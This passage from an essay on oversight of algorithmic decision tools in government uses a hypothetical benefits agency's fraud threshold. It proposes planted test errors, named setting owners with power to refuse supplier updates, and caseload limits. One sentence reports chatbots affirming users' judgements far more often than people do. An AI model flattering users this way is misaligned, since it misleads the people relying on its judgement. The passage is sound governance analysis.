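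The comparison with finance is imperfect because a bank has an outside regulator that can fine its managers. Without a similar outside body, perhaps a national auditor, a benefits agency's list of owners would be an internal document with no consequences. In courts, a manager who set the thresholds in a judge's software could threaten the judge's independence. *From Human in the Loop to Institutional Oversight* recommends dedicated oversight bodies for judicial AI because judges may lack full control over the systems they use.

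Agencies could weaken the scheme by naming somebody junior, naming five people jointly, or moving the owner to another post every year. The British regime shows that large organisations can draw up such lists, but the existence of the lists doesn't show whether decisions improve as a result.

### Finding out whether reviewers can catch errors

Most systems already record overrides, so monitoring them takes little extra work. Green suggests using the records to check for racial disparities, which is a better use than judging reviewers by how often they disagree with the system.

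Planting known errors is a much better way to learn whether officials notice mistakes. Airports already do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and recording whether the screener notices. A benefits agency could put one invented claim among every hundred real ones and remove it before any letter went out. An official who handles forty files a day would see an invented claim every two or three days, or nearly ninety a year.

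The agency should report the results by office, because each official is tested on too few planted errors to measure that person's detection rate precisely. If an official catches 8 of 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. If an office catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%. Reporting by office also makes headquarters answerable, because an office that misses half the errors probably has too little time or information, and headquarters decides how much of each it gets.

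Headquarters could evade the test by planting only obvious errors, or only wrongful grants and no wrongful refusals. Even a test designed in good faith covers only the errors that somebody thought to plant. If headquarters staff have never heard of failed trial weeks, they won't invent a claimant who had one. The evidence for the method in government offices is indirect. The closest thing to a trial is the technical fault in Allegheny County, which introduced errors accidentally.

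### Making disagreement as easy as agreement

Headquarters could require Mr Holm to give written reasons both when he accepts a recommendation and when he overrides one, or in neither case. It could also hide the recommendation until he has recorded a provisional answer. Green cites research in which this improved the decisions people made with an algorithm's help.

Requiring Mr Holm to give reasons for every decision would take forty minutes of his day, at one minute for each of forty files. Requiring them for a random tenth of his decisions, whichever way they went, would take four minutes. Staff might paste in stock phrases or let software write the reasons for them.

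Equal effort isn't always an improvement, though. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the tool when they overruled it, and extra paperwork might have prevented some of their mistakes. Green lists written reasons and a supervisor's approval among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate. An agency should therefore check whether its officials' overrides are mostly right before making overriding easier.

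### Time, caseloads and colleagues

A minimum review time is easy to write into law but easy to evade, because an official can leave a file open without reading it. A limit on caseloads is harder to evade, because headquarters has to hire enough people to stay within it. Reviewing 10,000 refusals for twenty minutes each would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly a year's work for two full-time officials.

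Headquarters might respond by sending fewer cases to people and automating the rest, which isn't necessarily bad. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that case-by-case review turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. It recommends reserving such review for cases involving large sums or vulnerable people and monitoring the others as a group. The evidence on timing comes mostly from extremes such as Cigna's 1.2 seconds, so a legislature can't use it to judge whether ten minutes is enough.

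Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that lawmakers pay too much attention to the reviewer and the screen. She says professionals develop their expertise through other people, so their ability to oversee a tool depends on their relationships with colleagues, the tool's developers and the people affected. Software can weaken those relationships. If a risk score looks certain, an official may not bother to ask a colleague. She cites a study in which leading chatbots affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than other people did, and users preferred the chatbots that agreed with them.

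Banks's argument suggests an easy remedy for Ms Vega's problem. Each caseworker sees a failed trial week now and then and treats it as an oddity. If five of them compared notes once a month with someone who could edit the form, they would soon notice the pattern. But the meetings would change nothing without that person, and Banks's approach doesn't make anyone in particular answerable. Her evidence comes from research on how expertise develops in fields such as radiology and policing, not from a trial in which more conversation led to fewer errors.

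### A benefits agency lowers its fraud threshold

A hypothetical agency handles 100,000 claims a year and uses a tool that gives each one a fraud score. If the score is above 80, a reviewer looks at the claim and either clears it or stops the payment. The agency's reviewers have 2,000 hours a year for this work. An analyst, under pressure to find more fraud, lowers the threshold to 70.

Suppose reviewers stop every fraudulent claim they see, and clear 90% of honest claimants when they have an hour per file but only 60% when they have twenty minutes.

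| | Threshold 80 | Threshold 70, same staff | Threshold 70, more staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 2,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Fraudulent claims stopped | 600 | 900 | 900 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 1,400 | 5,100 | 5,100 |
| Time per file | 60 minutes | 20 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Honest claimants who lose their payment | 140 | 2,040 | 510 |

The analyst changed one number, the threshold, which cut the review time by two-thirds. The agency stops 300 more fraudulent claims but also wrongly stops 1,900 more honest ones. Most of that harm comes from rushed reviews rather than the threshold, since with enough staff the agency would have wrongly stopped 370 more honest claims.

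The override figures do not plainly show a problem. Reviewers used to clear 1,260 people a year and now clear 3,060, so a spokesman could truthfully say that they are rescuing more people than before.

| Proposal | What it would have recorded | What it would have delayed | What it would have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before first use | The evidence for using the tool at 80 | The change, if the approval covered the threshold | Possibly the change |
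| Notice and comment | The agency's reasons and the public's objections | The change, probably by months | Possibly the change |
| Public log | The old and new values, the date, and 4,000 extra flags | The change, by the day or so it takes to rerun old claims | Nothing directly |
| Named owner | Who accepted the extra flags | The change, until the owner agreed | An analyst acting alone |
| Record of objections | A warning from the review team, and who overruled it | The change, until somebody answered the warning | Later claims that nobody knew |
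| Planted errors | A fall in honest claims cleared, from 90% to 60% | Nothing | Some later harm, if the agency reacted |
| Equal effort | Reasons for stopping payments as well as for clearing people | Nothing | Some wrongful stops |
| Caseload limit | A backlog of 4,000 files | Reviews, until the agency hired staff | The cut to twenty minutes |
| Meetings with developers | The kinds of honest claimant that the new threshold catches | Nothing | Repeated errors of the same kind |

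Talbert's test gives an uncertain result here. He excludes threshold adjustments that neither alter the available reasoning nor materially affect outcomes. This adjustment affects outcomes, so the exclusion doesn't cover it. But reviewers can still clear anyone for any lawful reason, so the change seems to fail his second condition, and the agency could argue that it needs no public notice. A large enough effect on outcomes should be sufficient to require notice. The legislature would then have to define "large enough" carefully, because a trigger of 5% of all claims would miss this change, which affects only 4% of claims but triples the number of people under suspicion.

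A caseload limit could harm honest claimants if the agency stops payments as soon as the tool flags a claim, because they would wait in the backlog without money. The limit works only if payments continue until someone has reviewed the claim.

The analyst might still have been right to want a lower threshold. Stopping 300 more frauds may be worth 370 wrongful stops if the agency corrects its mistakes quickly, and a legislature could reasonably decide either way. It could base that decision on the figures from the log and the rerun.

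### When the owner of a setting doesn't control it

Suppose the agency follows this advice and names Ms Lind, a director, as the owner of the fraud threshold. A supplier built the tool, keeps its weights secret and updates it every quarter. The next update raises most scores by about five points. Her threshold is still 70, but it now flags roughly the same people as a threshold of 65 would have before the update. The published list still names her as responsible, although she did not approve the change.

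The objection is that naming an owner only passes Mr Holm's problem to someone more senior. Ms Lind signs whatever the supplier sends because she can't judge it, and the agency can blame her when something goes wrong. The law may not clearly separate the supplier's duties from the agency's either. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier describe an uneven division of responsibility between suppliers and users even for the narrow task of countering automation bias.

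Wang and Liu point out that a process can have many approvers while one person can overrule them all, so an organisation chart won't show whether Ms Lind has control. In their terms, a person has independent authority only if others can't normally waive the need for that person's acceptance. For Ms Lind that means, at a minimum, that no update takes effect until she accepts it, that the previous version keeps running if she refuses, and that she can suspend the tool without asking the supplier.

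With those powers she would be much better placed than Mr Holm. She has four updates a year to consider, while he has forty files a day. She can also see what happens across all the claims without the secret weights. If she runs last quarter's claims through both versions, she will see that the new one flags thousands more people.

Financial regulators already expect something like this. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform run by a sister company, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 a regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer more than £80,000 under the rules for senior managers. It faulted him for not making sure that the bank had properly checked whether the supplier was ready. He was responsible for this even though the supplier did the work, and he could have done it.

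The objection is still partly right. Rerunning old claims shows which recommendations changed, but not which were right, and it can't reveal facts that the form doesn't cover. So Ms Lind would also have to read the appeals and have somebody interview a random sample of claimants. If the agency made her the owner of two hundred settings, she would soon be approving them at Mr Holm's speed. If the tool rewrote its own weights every night, she would have no update to refuse. She could only set limits in advance, such as a maximum number of flags per week, and have the tool stop when it reached them.

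A large ministry can insist on the right to refuse updates, but a small town may lack the bargaining power and have to accept the supplier's standard contract. Several towns could buy together to get better terms. If a town still can't get that right, it doesn't control the setting, and publishing that fact would be more honest than publishing Ms Lind's name. The town should then decide these claims without the tool, which is also Green's default when a tool isn't open to scrutiny and the decision calls for judgement.

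The owner could still become a moral crumple zone for the people above her. If a minister demands 5% more fraud savings and she lowers the threshold to deliver them, the record should include the minister's instruction. Green would reduce the blame on front-line staff when nobody could reasonably expect them to do the oversight asked of them, and the same principle should apply to an owner.

The kind of blame Ms Lind faces also matters. Rosenbacke and colleagues want reviews to judge how someone made a decision rather than how it turned out, because otherwise people protect themselves, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. If Ms Lind answers only for fraud that gets through, she has an incentive to keep lowering the threshold. She should also answer for honest claimants who are flagged, which requires the agency to count them.

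The objection therefore holds against a list of names but not against a person with the power to refuse. To tell which of these an agency has, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking for a name, a date, a number, and a stop that someone has used or tested. Ms Lind could test her stop by refusing a harmless update and checking on Monday which version is running.
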